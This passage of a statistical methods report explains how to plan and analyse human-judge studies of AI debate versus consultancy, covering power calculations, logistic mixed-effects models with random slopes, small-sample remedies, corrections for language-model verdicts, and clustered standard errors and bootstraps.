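The team could collect more verdicts from the same judges, up to 1,200 if every judge decides every question. Collecting all 1,200 would raise the power to 76% for a 10-point gap, but only to about 27% for a 5-point gap. Even if the same judges and questions could supply unlimited verdicts, the judge and question terms would still leave a standard error of 3 points, and power for a 5-point gap would reach only about 39%.

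New questions alone wouldn't solve this. With 20 judges, even unlimited questions and verdicts would give at most about 61% power to detect a 5-point gap, because the judge term would remain. All the normal approximations used here slightly overstate power when there are few judges. A test that accounts for having only 20 judges requires an estimate about 2.09 standard errors from zero, rather than 1.96, which lowers the maximum power to about 56%.

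Westfall, Kenny and Judd worked out power calculations for crossed studies in 2014, and Judd and colleagues later extended them to more designs. They describe the ceiling as surprising because, in their experience, many researchers assume that enough participants will always produce adequate power. In one of their examples, participants respond to items that each appear in only one condition, the true effect is half a standard deviation, and differences between items account for 30% of the total variance. By their formula, power would level off at about 20% with eight items and 70% with 32, even with unlimited participants (own arithmetic). They also mention a meta-analysis whose studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items.

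Debate studies with a few dozen trained judges often have the opposite imbalance, with more questions than judges. But if a team uses separate questions for debate and consultancy, the study moves closer to that example, because the general difficulty of the questions no longer cancels out when the two are compared.

### What an extra judge, question or verdict is worth

The same formula shows what the team would gain by doubling different parts of the 20-judge study. Each row assumes that judges and questions remain evenly divided between the protocols.

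| Change | Judges | Questions | Verdicts | Standard error | Power for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 | 400 | 5.0 points | 52% |
| Twice the questions | 20 | 120 | 400 | 4.8 points | 55% |
| Twice the judges, half the work each | 40 | 60 | 400 | 4.7 points | 56% |
| Twice the verdicts from the same judges | 20 | 60 | 800 | 4.1 points | 69% |
| Twice the judges, same work each | 40 | 60 | 800 | 3.8 points | 75% |
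| Twice the judges and questions, same work each | 40 | 120 | 800 | 3.5 points | 81% |

At this size, the main problem is having too few verdicts. One more judge who gives 20 verdicts reduces the variance by about 4%, and 20 more verdicts spread over the existing judges reduce it by 3%. One more question, without extra verdicts, reduces it by only 0.25%. As the number of verdicts grows, the residual term shrinks, so adding judges and questions helps relatively more.

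*Power, Dominance, and Constraint* compares research traditions that test many participants on a few trials each with traditions that test a few participants on many trials, and concludes that adding participants gives the greatest power. In the table, 40 judges giving 10 verdicts each also provide more power than 20 judges giving 20 each. But the difference is only 4 percentage points, and the team has to find and train twice as many judges.

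Two rules of thumb from Judd and colleagues apply here. When participants and items vary about equally, it usually helps most to increase whichever sample is smaller. Otherwise, it helps more to increase the sample with the larger variance. They also suggest giving each group of participants different items, which can make a large difference. If 30 participants give 15 responses each, splitting them into three groups would cover 45 items instead of 15.

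Costs can be built into the calculation. If c_J, c_Q and c_V are the costs of one more judge, question and verdict, the cheapest way to reach a given standard error is to have

verdicts per judge = √[(4V_R/V_J) × (c_J/c_V)]

verdicts per question = √[(4V_R/V_Q) × (c_Q/c_V)]

Suppose recruiting and training a judge takes ten hours, preparing a question takes two, and each verdict takes half an hour. With the variances used above, the best design has about 36 verdicts per judge and 11 per question. To reach 80% power for a 10-point gap, the team would need 27 judges, 92 questions and 972 verdicts, which would take about 940 hours. If judges needed no training and recruiting each one took only half an hour, the best number of verdicts per judge would fall to eight. Debate studies can therefore sensibly use either a small trained panel or a large crowd giving one or a few verdicts each, depending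 on whether the researchers need skilled judges.

Repeating questions also reduces variance only up to a limit. Miller considers a case where AI models answer questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the average score by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

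A team could also reduce the variances themselves by choosing more similar judges or filtering out unusual questions. Judd and colleagues warn that the results then generalize only to people and items that would have passed the same filter. A debate study with carefully screened judges gives more precise results about such judges, which may be what an AI company needs if it plans to employ them, but the results are less useful for learning about the public.

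### Estimating power by simulation

The formulas don't account for judges dropping out, some judges working faster than others, or questions sharing stories, all of which happen in real studies. Judd and colleagues provide a web application that calculates power for many designs, but their formula for counterbalanced studies assumes that every judge responds to every question. Users also have to enter a standard deviation of 10 points between judges as 5, because Judd and colleagues code the conditions as +1 and −1.

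A simulation can handle these complications. The team assumes a true gap, simulates its study thousands of times with that gap, and counts how often the planned test detects it. *Power Analyses*, a tutorial for the statistical language R, demonstrates this approach for several designs, including studies with crossed participants and items and studies with right-or-wrong outcomes. For a debate study, the steps are as follows.

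1. **Choose the true values.** These are the average accuracy under each protocol, the spread of skill between judges and of difficulty between questions, and the spread of the benefit of debate across both. Simulators usually add these effects together as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because adding percentage points could push a judge above 100%. An accuracy of 75% is 1.10 in log-odds and 85% is 1.73. Near 80% accuracy, 10 points correspond to about 0.6 and 15 points to about 0.9.

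2. **Generate judges and questions.** Draw a skill and a personal benefit from debate for each judge, then a difficulty and a benefit for each question. If questions share stories or several judges read one transcript, draw values for the stories and transcripts too.

3. **Assign protocols.** Use the rule that the real study will use, including limits such as one question per story for each judge. Remove some sessions at random to imitate dropouts.

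4. **Draw the verdicts.** Suppose a judge's skill adds 0.5 and a question's difficulty subtracts 0.4. With consultancy, the log-odds are 1.10 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.20, a 77% chance of being right. Debate adds 0.64 on average, but suppose it helps this judge by 0.2 less than average and this question by 0.3 more. The log-odds are then 1.94, or 87%. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and records a correct verdict if it is below the relevant chance.

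5. **Run the planned test.** Use exactly the analysis intended for the real data, and record the estimated gap, its confidence interval and whether p is below 0.05.

6. **Repeat.** The share of simulated studies with a significant result is the estimated power. With 1,000 repetitions and a true power of 80%, the estimate will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the truth.

7. **Vary the assumptions.** Repeat the whole procedure with smaller and larger variances, fewer verdicts and different accuracies.

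Average accuracies need checking before the main run, because variation between judges and questions on the log-odds scale pulls them towards 50%. A simulation that starts from log-odds of 1.10 (equivalent to 75%) will average slightly below 75%. The team can generate one very large dataset, compare its average accuracies with the intended ones, and adjust the starting values.

Researchers can also check the test for false positives by running the simulation with an average gap of zero, while still letting the benefit of debate vary between judges and questions. A sound test should find a significant gap in about 5% of these simulated studies. If the test finds one in 15%, its apparent power can't be trusted, because it reports gaps that don't exist too often. Setting the variation to zero as well would hide this problem, since ignoring clusters does no harm when nothing varies between them.

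The hardest part is choosing variances that nobody has measured. A team can check its choices by working out how often debate would lower accuracy. For example, if debate raises accuracy by 10 points on average and its effect is normally distributed, a standard deviation of 10 points between judges implies that debate makes about one judge in six less accurate. A standard deviation of 15 points between questions implies that it lowers accuracy on a quarter of them. If these shares seem too high or too low, the team can change the standard deviations.

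Power depends considerably on the standard deviations assumed. For the design with 40 judges, 120 questions and 800 verdicts, the variance formula gives 81% power to detect a 10-point gap. If the standard deviations were 5 points between judges and 10 between questions, power would be 90%. If they were 15 and 20, it would be 68%. A single power figure in a research plan is therefore falsely precise, and a range is more useful. I'd trust a plan that still has adequate power under the less favourable values far more than one that reaches exactly 80% under the team's best guess.

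### Adding verdicts from language models

Language models can read thousands of debate transcripts cheaply, but using their verdicts as if they were human ones to make up for a shortage of human verdicts risks false positives, even when the models agree well with people. Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. For right-or-wrong scores, a model can have a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with human raters and still produce false positives about 37% of the time. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers conventionally call 0.81 almost perfect agreement. Small errors that consistently favour one condition look like a real effect, and thousands of model verdicts make that effect appear very certain.

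Arawjo also demonstrates the problem using 860 real student essays on four topics. Six language models scored the essays, and their average scores agreed with human raters' scores with a kappa of 0.66. The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47).

Prediction-powered inference uses a small random sample of human verdicts to correct the model's errors. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 90% of 1,000 debate transcripts. People judge a random 50 of these transcripts and get 80% right, while the model gets 88% of the same 50 right. The model scored 8 points higher than people on those 50, so the corrected estimate of human accuracy on all 1,000 is 90 − 8 = 82%. A newer version gives the model's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they predict the human ones. With a weight of 0.5,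 the estimate would be 81%, and with a weight of 0 it would be 80%, the accuracy of the human sample.

The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the correction, which rests on just 50 human verdicts. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human verdicts the combined data are worth:

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)]

N_lab is the number of human verdicts per condition, N is the number of items the model scored, and ρ here is the correlation between human and model scores, not the intraclass correlation. With 50 human verdicts and 1,000 model verdicts, the data are equivalent to about 62 human verdicts if ρ² is 0.2, 81 if it is 0.4, and 116 if it is 0.6. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a model below about 0.2. The accompanying software, evalstats, does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, and the paper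 recommends at least 30. Researchers also need to tune the model on separate data, or the correction will underestimate its errors.

Even a ρ² of 0.4 may be unattainable in debate studies. A model that reads only the transcript has no information about which person will judge it or whether that person's attention will lapse. At best, it can predict the share of people who would judge that transcript correctly. Suppose human accuracy averages 80% and this share varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 20 points. Differences between transcripts then account for a quarter of the variance in human verdicts, so ρ² can't exceed 0.25. The standard deviation would have to be about 25 points for even a perfect model to reach 0.4. Arawjo's related recommendation is that people label everything by hand unless they would agree substantially with one another.

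Model verdicts also don't add human judges. The effective-number formula treats the human verdicts as independent, but in a debate study they may all come from a few people. If the benefit of debate varies between people, the judge term stays the same size however many transcripts the model reads. Mixed-effects models could represent that variation, but Arawjo leaves a version of the formula for them to future work.

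The correction needs a transcript that both a person and a model can score, so it suits static debates. In an interactive debate, the judge's questions shape the transcript, so additional sessions would still need human judges, or a model asking the questions in their place. Having a model play an imaginary participant doesn't help. Arawjo explains that a model given only the participant's condition makes the same prediction for everyone in that condition, so the corrected result is no more precise than the human data alone.

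Without human verdicts, model verdicts can show only how debate affects models. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgments but didn't help weaker AI models do so. A team relying on those models alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about people.

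## Analysing verdicts with a mixed-effects model

The simulations in the previous section generate verdicts from assumed values for judges' skill, questions' difficulty and the benefit of debate. A logistic mixed-effects model instead uses real verdicts to estimate the average benefit of debate and how much judges and questions vary. The standard error reflects this variation, so a single analysis can account for verdicts that share a judge or a question. But the analyst has to choose which kinds of variation to include, and this choice can change the p-value a lot.

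### Building the model term by term

The simplest version has no clusters:

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁X

Here p is the probability that a verdict is correct, and X is +½ for a debate and −½ for a consultancy. In log-odds, β₀ is the accuracy midway between the two protocols and β₁ is the benefit of debate. With accuracies of 75% for consultancy and 85% for debate, β₀ is 1.42 and β₁ is 0.64. Testing whether β₁ is zero gives almost the same p-value as comparing the two percentages directly, because this model still treats every verdict as independent.

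The next step adds a random intercept for each judge and each question:

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁X + a_j + b_q

The term a_j is how far judge j's general accuracy is above or below the average, and b_q is the same for question q. Together they account for differences in skill and difficulty. The software assumes that the 20 judges' skills follow a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates its standard deviation, rather than treating each judge's skill as a separate unknown. The reason, given by Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, is that a repeat of the experiment would recruit different people, so researchers need to know how much skill varies across the population more than they need the values for this particular group.

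The full model adds random slopes:

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁X + a_j + b_q + (c_j + d_q)X

The term c_j is positive if debate helps judge j more than average, and d_q is positive if debate helps more than average on question q. Analysts usually also estimate the correlation between a judge's intercept and slope. This correlation could be negative if judges who already question consultants skilfully have high general accuracy and gain little from debate. The equation has no separate error term because the probability of a correct verdict already accounts for chance errors, such as a judge with an 80% chance of being right still being wrong one time in five.

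Many papers give their model in the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R. The full model looks like this:

`correct ~ protocol + (1 + protocol | judge) + (1 + protocol | question)`

Inside each bracket, `1` stands for the intercept and `protocol` for the slope. If a paper reports only `(1 | judge)`, its model has a random intercept for each judge and no other random effects.

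When judges see both protocols equally often, their general skill cancels out of the gap between protocols, so omitting the judges' random intercepts mainly reduces power. Judges also differ in how much debate helps them, and those differences remain in the gap, so omitting the random slopes produces false positives.

### Which terms a design needs

A study can support a random slope only if the same judge or question appears several times under each protocol. Barr (2013) points out in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* that one verdict per protocol is not enough to separate variation in the slope from random error. The table below applies Barr and colleagues' rules to debate studies.

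| Cluster | How the study uses it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Judge or question | Several verdicts under each protocol | Intercept and slope |
| Judge or question | One verdict under each protocol | Intercept |
| Judge or question | Several verdicts, all under one protocol | Intercept |
| Judge or question | One verdict in total | None |
| Story | Several questions, used under both protocols | Intercept and slope, as well as the question terms |
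| Transcript | Several judges read it | Intercept |
| Transcript | One judge reads it | None |

A transcript never gets a slope, because it is either a debate or a consultancy.

A debater's persuasiveness helps judges when the debater is honest and misleads them when the debater is dishonest. A single intercept per debater would mix these opposite effects and could come out near zero. Giving each debater separate intercepts for the honest and dishonest roles avoids this.

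When a study uses different questions for each protocol, *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* (He and Lee, 2022) suggests estimating the variance in difficulty separately for each condition. It reanalyses an experiment in which 26 people classified words for insects and fruit. The variance in difficulty was 0.05 for insects and 0.75 for fruit, but a model with one shared variance estimated it at 0.22 for both. The standard error of the difference between the conditions was 0.31 with the shared variance and 0.37 with separate ones. Debate studies could easily have the same problem if judges almost always get a few questions wrong under consultancy but do well on nearly all questions under debate.

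### One dataset analysed three ways

Suppose ten judges each decide 20 debates and 20 consultancies, with a different question for each of the 400 verdicts. No real team could afford that many questions, but using them leaves judges as the only clusters. The data are invented, and the results are this report's own calculations.

| Judge | Debates correct (of 20) | Consultancies correct (of 20) | Gap in points |
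|---|---|---|---|
| J01 | 20 | 19 | +5 |
| J02 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| J03 | 17 | 9 | +40 |
| J04 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| J05 | 11 | 15 | −20 |
| J06 | 18 | 13 | +25 |
| J07 | 17 | 19 | −10 |
| J08 | 13 | 9 | +20 |
| J09 | 15 | 10 | +25 |
| J10 | 17 | 14 | +15 |
| All | 160 of 200 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | +10 |

Fitting a logistic model takes a computer, but when all judges have equal numbers of verdicts, you can fit a linear version of each model to the 0 and 1 scores with a calculator. The added terms serve the same purposes in the linear version.

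The naive test uses the formula for independent verdicts, √(0.16/200 + 0.21/200), which gives a standard error of 4.30 points.

The intercept-only model removes differences in judges' general skill. Overall accuracy ranges from 55% for J08 to 98% for J01, and these differences account for about 9% of the total variance. The remaining variance per verdict is 0.1722, so the standard error is √(4 × 0.1722/400), or 4.15 percentage points. The standard error falls because the model accounts for some of the noise but does not yet allow for differences in how much judges benefit from debate.

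The model with random slopes bases its standard error on how much the gap between protocols varies from judge to judge. These gaps have a standard deviation of 18.26 points, so with ten judges the standard error is 18.26/√10, or 5.77 points. With 20 verdicts per judge under each protocol, chance alone would give the gaps a standard deviation of about 13 points. The remaining variance implies that the true benefit also varies between judges, with a standard deviation of about 13 points.

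| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive test | 4.30 points | +2 to +18 | 0.02 |
| Judge intercepts | 4.15 points | +2 to +18 | 0.02 |
| Judge intercepts and slopes | 5.77 points | −3 to +23 | 0.12 |

The estimated gap is 10 points in all three analyses. The first two treat it as supported by 400 verdicts. In the third, the result depends on ten judges, one of whom, J03, happened to do 40 points better with debate. Without J03, the average gap would be 6.7 points.

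The p-value in the middle row is no more trustworthy than the naive one, even though a paper could accurately report it as coming from a mixed-effects model used to account for repeated judgments.

### Turning log-odds into percentage points

A logistic model gives the benefit of debate in log-odds, which few readers can interpret. A benefit of 0.64 raises a judge's accuracy from 50% to about 65%, from 75% to 85%, or from 95% to about 97%. For small effects, multiplying the benefit in log-odds by p(1 − p), where p is midway between the two accuracies, gives a good approximation of the change in accuracy.

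Some papers instead report an odds ratio, which is the exponential of the difference in log-odds. A benefit of 0.64 is an odds ratio of 1.9, but in the middle example it makes judges only 1.13 times as likely to be right.

The fixed effect (β₁ in the equations above) is also easy to misread. He and Lee define it as the effect for average participants and items, so it describes a typical judge on a typical question. Converting it to percentage points does not give the average gap over all judges and questions. The logistic curve flattens near 0% and 100%, so the same effect shifts people near those extremes by fewer percentage points.

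Suppose a typical judge on a typical question has an accuracy of 75% with consultancy and 85% with debate, and that judge skill and question difficulty have standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.0 in log-odds. Averaged over all judges and questions, the accuracies are about 70% and 79%, so the gap is a little over 9 points instead of 10. When accuracy is close to 100%, the average gap can be larger than the typical one. If the typical accuracies were 95% and 98%, the averages would be about 91% and 96%, a gap of nearly 5 points instead of 3, because accuracy has more room to improve for weaker judges and on harder questions.

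To get the average gap, an analyst simulates many judges and questions from the estimated distributions, predicts accuracy under both protocols, and averages the differences. An organisation needs this average to estimate how many errors debate would prevent across a whole panel. The typical-judge figure is useful for predicting the effect on one ordinary judge. A paper should say which figure it reports, especially if its judges differ a lot.

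### The dispute over random slopes

*Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a speech-perception study, describes including all random intercepts as uncontroversial, but identifies two opposing schools of thought on random slopes. One includes every slope the design allows, and the other includes only those that clearly improve the fit.

Barr and colleagues supported the first school by simulating 100,000 experiments for each of several designs, with 24 participants and 12 or 24 items. When items appeared in both conditions and there was no true effect, models with intercepts alone produced false positives in 44% of experiments with 12 items and 50% of those with 24. The full model produced them in about 6%. The extra items made the intercept-only model worse because they shrank its standard error without improving its estimate of how participants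 differed.

The intercept-only model detected more real effects than the full model, but only because it gave more significant results whether or not an effect existed. After Barr and colleagues corrected for the false positives, its power with 24 items was 53%, against 59% for the full model.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, accept that omitting real slopes is dangerous, but they show that including unnecessary ones reduces power. In simulated response times for 50 participants and 20 items, the full model had 36% power and the intercept-only model 46% when the effect was the same for everyone. The full model's false-positive rate was 3%, below the intended 5%. The full model also lost power when the slopes varied too little for the data to show the variation clearly.

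Matuschek and colleagues recommend starting with the full model and removing terms as long as the fit doesn't get significantly worse. They use a significance threshold of 0.2 because the usual 0.05 would discard too many real slopes. In their simulations, this procedure had more power than the full model when slopes varied little, and its false-positive rate was never much above the highest rate the full model reached. The relative gain in power was larger with 30 participants and 10 items.

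Barr and colleagues had already objected to choosing terms this way. Researchers design experiments to detect average effects, so a test for slopes will often miss variation that exists. A researcher could also adjust the procedure's many small decisions, such as the threshold and the order of removal, until the main result became significant. Matuschek and colleagues reply that the purpose is to find a plausible model, not a small p-value, and that publishing data and code lets readers check the analysis.

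The two simulations conflict less than the papers' conclusions do, because they assumed different amounts of variation. Barr and colleagues drew the slope variances from the same range as the residual variance, so the slopes had a very large effect. In the debate examples so far, the residual variance was 0.15, and the slope variances were only 0.01 for judges and 0.0225 for questions. With 20 judges, 50 questions and 200 verdicts, an intercept-only model would produce false positives about 8% of the time, which is a problem but not a severe one. With 1,000 verdicts from the same judges and questions, the rate would be about 21% (own arithmetic, using the linear approximation).

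With so few judges, a test can't reliably show whether the benefit of debate varies between them. Suppose 20 judges give ten verdicts each, and the benefit has a true standard deviation of 10 points between judges. A test at the 5% level would detect this variation in about one study in eight, and a test at the 20% level in about one in three. Selecting the model's terms from the data would therefore usually remove a random slope that reflects real variation.

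The better default for a debate study is to include slopes for both judges and questions, chosen before seeing the data. Including them reduces power somewhat, so the team should allow for that when choosing the sample size. Matuschek and colleagues' method makes more sense when an earlier study with many judges has shown that the benefit barely varies, which no debate study cited here has done.

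### What goes wrong with 10 to 20 judges

A model can include the right slopes and still estimate them poorly. The software effectively takes the observed variation between judges and subtracts the amount expected by chance. If the judges differ less than expected by chance, the result is negative, and the software reports zero because a variance can't be negative. Analysts call this a singular fit. The software also warns of a singular fit when the estimated correlation between intercepts and slopes is exactly +1 or −1.

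In the study just described, with 20 judges giving ten verdicts each, the estimate would be zero more than a third of the time, even though debate helps some judges much more than others. With ten judges, it would be zero in more than 40% of such studies (own arithmetic). A zero estimate is therefore weak evidence that judges respond alike. It also removes the judge term from the standard error, so the full model gives the same answer as one without the slope.

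Sometimes the software doesn't reach a stable solution. Researchers then simplify the model, but they don't agree on the order in which to remove terms. *Towards a distributed connectionist account of cognates and interlingual homographs*, a study of bilingual word recognition, planned to remove the correlations first, then the slope with the smallest variance, and to keep the intercepts throughout. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* removed item effects first. *ManyBabies 3*, a multi-laboratory study of infants, first removed the terms that mattered least to its theory.

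The simulations favour removing correlations first, because this gave the same false-positive rates as the full model. Barr and colleagues warn that the result depends on how the analyst codes the protocol, and their simulations used the −½ and +½ coding given above. Removing the slopes should be the last resort, because they provide the protection against false positives.

*The pleasure of effort*, an experiment on mental effort, dropped random slopes after convergence failures and singular fits, then used 5,000 simulations to check whether this had inflated false positives. The simulated false-positive rates were between 5.2% and 5.5%. But the simulations couldn't have detected inflation from dropping the slopes, because they replaced the outcome with random noise, in which the effect doesn't vary between participants.

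Even with a good estimate of the variation, p-values tend to be too small when there are few judges. The most common method is the Wald test, which divides the estimate by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution, as if the standard error were known exactly. In the invented dataset, this would give p = 0.08 for the model with slopes. Using a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, to account for having only ten judges, gives p = 0.12.

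A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without the protocol effect, gives slightly fewer false positives than a Wald test. For right-or-wrong answers from 25 participants on 12 items per condition, He and Lee found false-positive rates of 6.0% for the likelihood-ratio test and 6.7% for the Wald test. These rates are for a correct model, and leaving out random slopes would inflate them much more than the choice of test does. A study with ten judges would probably have higher false-positive rates than one with 25.

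A mixed-effects model can handle a judge with a perfect score. J01 got all 20 debates right, so a separate estimate of that judge's log-odds would be infinite, but the model pulls extreme judges towards the rest. If a typical judge had 85% accuracy and skill had a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, the estimate for someone with 20 out of 20 would be about 93%. The serious problem comes when a whole protocol or subgroup has no wrong verdicts. The best-fitting effect is then infinite, and the software stops at some huge value with an even larger standard error. A likelihood-ratio test still works in this case, but a Wald test can give a p-value close to 1 even though the observed difference is as large as it could be.

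### Remedies for small studies

A parametric bootstrap replaces the normal distribution with one made for the study at hand. The analyst fits the model without a protocol effect but with all its random terms, and uses it to simulate a thousand or more new sets of verdicts with the same judges, questions and assignments. For each one, the analyst fits the models with and without the protocol effect and records the likelihood-ratio statistic. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one. (The cluster bootstrap in the next section resamples the real verdicts instead.)

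The parametric bootstrap handles small numbers of judges well, provided that the fitted model is roughly right. If the estimated slope variance, which measures how much the effect of debate varies between judges, is zero, every simulated judge benefits equally from debate and the p-value is still too small. Analysts who get a singular fit should repeat the bootstrap with a plausible amount of variation, such as a standard deviation of 0.6 in log-odds, which is about 10 percentage points near 80% accuracy.

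Small-sample corrections are quicker. The Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger methods estimate the test's degrees of freedom, and Kenward–Roger also adjusts the standard error. Both were designed for linear models, and lme4 users can't apply them directly to a logistic one. But an analyst can fit a linear model to the 0 and 1 scores and apply a correction to that. The linear model should agree closely with the logistic one when accuracies are mostly between about 20% and 80%, but it is less reliable near 100%. For a balanced study in which only judges vary, the correction amounts to the t-test on judges' individual gaps used for the invented dataset.

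Bayesian models deal with zero variances more directly. The analyst specifies a prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data, and the software combines it with the verdicts. A common choice for the standard deviation of a slope is a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a scale of 0.5 in log-odds, its median is 0.34, or about 5 points near 80% accuracy, and there is a 5% chance of a value above 0.98, or about 16 points. The model then accounts for a range of possible variances, so the interval for the benefit of debate doesn't shrink just because the best-fitting variance is zero.

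A Bayesian analysis is also easier to interpret because, unlike a p-value, it can give the probability that debate improves average accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. That probability depends on the model and the priors, and with ten judges the prior for the slope variance will affect it noticeably. Researchers should therefore state their priors in percentage points, explain why they chose them, and show the results with a wider prior. If the conclusion changes when the prior's scale goes from 0.5 to 1.0, the data from the judges don't contain enough information to settle the question.

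Matuschek and colleagues note that full models usually converge in a Bayesian setting, but they leave open whether fitting such complex models makes sense even then. A model can converge although the data contain almost no information about one of its terms. Comparing that term's prior with its posterior will reveal this, because the two will look nearly the same.

### Reading a published model

Many papers leave out the details a reader needs. Barr and colleagues found 20 articles in one psychology journal that used mixed-effects models. Six didn't describe the random effects, and another six used only random intercepts without saying why. A reader of a debate study can find most problems by asking the following questions. The human study in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is a good test case because the paper includes its equations.

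1. Which clusters have terms? Look for judges and questions first, then stories, transcripts and debaters. The COVID-19 study has an intercept for each participant but no term for claims, although its 896 sessions covered at most 121 claims, or at least seven sessions per claim on average. Its results therefore don't allow for another set of claims giving a different answer.

2. Which clusters have slopes for the protocol? The COVID-19 study has none, although judges who completed several sessions under both protocols would have allowed one. Its combined model tests whether the benefit of debate depends on a judge's prior beliefs. Under the original rule of Barr and colleagues, that interaction needed no judge slope, because beliefs differ only between judges. Barr later called the rule inadequate for such designs and recommended a slope for the part that varies within each judge, which here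 is the protocol.

3. How many clusters are there? Count judges and questions separately, and ignore the number of verdicts at first. The COVID-19 study has 68 judges, enough to estimate a slope variance reasonably well. With 10 to 20, look for a singular fit or a variance of zero, and don't accept either as proof that judges respond alike.

4. What did the researchers remove, and when did they decide to? A model that failed to converge may have lost the slopes that protected it. An order of removal set out in advance is much more convincing than one chosen afterwards.

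5. How did they get the p-value? A Wald test is acceptable with 68 judges and doubtful with 12. A parametric bootstrap, a t-test with the right degrees of freedom or a Bayesian interval with stated priors is better for small panels.

6. Is the effect in log-odds, an odds ratio or percentage points, and does it describe a typical judge or the average? The COVID-19 study gives an odds ratio of 1.55 for the interaction between beliefs and protocol, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74. The interval already includes 1, meaning no difference, and the missing slope and claim terms would probably make it wider.

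## Clustered standard errors, bootstraps and randomization tests

A mixed-effects model has to describe how skill, difficulty and the benefit of debate vary. Several simpler methods only require the analyst to state which verdicts belong together, and they use the data to account for how strongly those verdicts agree. Most of these methods only work well with many clusters, though, and debate studies rarely have many judges.

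### The clustered standard error

For the accuracy gap, the calculation starts with one number per judge:

e_j = (sum of judge j's debate scores minus p₁)/n₁ − (sum of judge j's consultancy scores minus p₂)/n₂

SE = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_J²)

As before, p₁ and p₂ are the overall shares correct and n₁ and n₂ the total numbers of verdicts. The analyst subtracts the relevant share, p₁ or p₂, from every score before adding. In the invented dataset with ten judges, J03 got 17 of 20 debates right, one more than the 16 expected from the average of 80%, and 9 of 20 consultancies, five fewer than the expected 14. So e for J03 is 1/200 + 5/200 = 0.03. The ten squares add up to 0.0030, and 60% of that sum comes from J03 and J05. The standard error is therefore 5.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 from the formula for independent verdicts (own arithmetic, as are all later figures for invented data).

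The formula works because it adds before it squares. If a judge's verdicts are unrelated, deviations above and below the average mostly cancel within the sum. If they lean the same way, they pile up and the square becomes large. Miller gives a version for a single average score that shows this directly:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_k − s̄)]

The sum runs over all pairs of different scores from the same cluster. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the result is roughly the ordinary standard error. If scores within each cluster agree perfectly, each cluster counts as a single observation.

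Social scientists developed this technique, and Miller brought it to the evaluation of language models in 2024. He applied it to the two reading tests mentioned earlier and to MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the translations of a problem as one cluster raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. He also recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions, and a debate paper could easily report its number of judges in the same way. When two models answer the same questions, Miller applies the formula to the difference between their scores on each question. A debate judge can't decide the same question twice, so a debate study has to take the difference for each judge, as the formula for e_j does.

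The formula allows any pattern of agreement within a cluster but assumes that different clusters are independent, so the analyst has to choose the right level of clustering. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Online Appendix for “Self-Persuasion”*, studied 473 debaters at competitions, whose beliefs shifted towards whichever side they had to argue. They clustered the data by team in their main analysis, then repeated it with rooms as clusters because four teams debate in each room. With rooms as clusters, the shift of 7.2 points still had a standard error of only 1.2. In a study of judges, those who discussed their verdicts with each other belong in the same cluster.

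### Resampling whole judges

The cluster bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by brute force:

1. Draw as many judges as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the verdicts of every judge drawn, and count a judge drawn twice as two people.
3. Recompute the accuracy gap.
4. Repeat several thousand times.
5. Use the standard deviation of these gaps as the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% as the confidence interval.

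For the ten invented judges, the standard error is again 5.5 points and the interval runs from about −1 to +21. The bootstrap is most useful for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as a ratio of error rates. Miller considers it unnecessary for plain averages over many questions. Chandrahas's Python library has a function that resamples whole clusters in this way. It is intended for clusters of repeated answers to one question or of questions about one passage.

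If each judge saw only one protocol, a bootstrap resample can contain too few judges from one of the protocols. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller found this problem when they simulated policy changes in six US states (*Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, 2007; journal version 2008). Many resamples included only one state with the change or only one without it. The test based on these resamples found an effect in 0.1% of simulated datasets that had none, rather than the intended 5%, so it would also miss nearly all real effects. Resampling the debate judges and the consultancy judges separately keeps both groups at full size.

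A bigger weakness for debate studies is that resampling only the judges leaves out the variation between questions. Suppose all judges see the same ten questions, and those ten happen to favour debate by 5 points more than similar questions would. Every judge's gap then includes the extra 5 points, and so does every resample, so the spread between resamples doesn't reflect this error. In the earlier invented study with ten questions, the chance selection of questions had a standard error of 4.7 points. Resampling only the questions leaves out the chance variation in which judges were recruited.

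### Resampling judges and questions together

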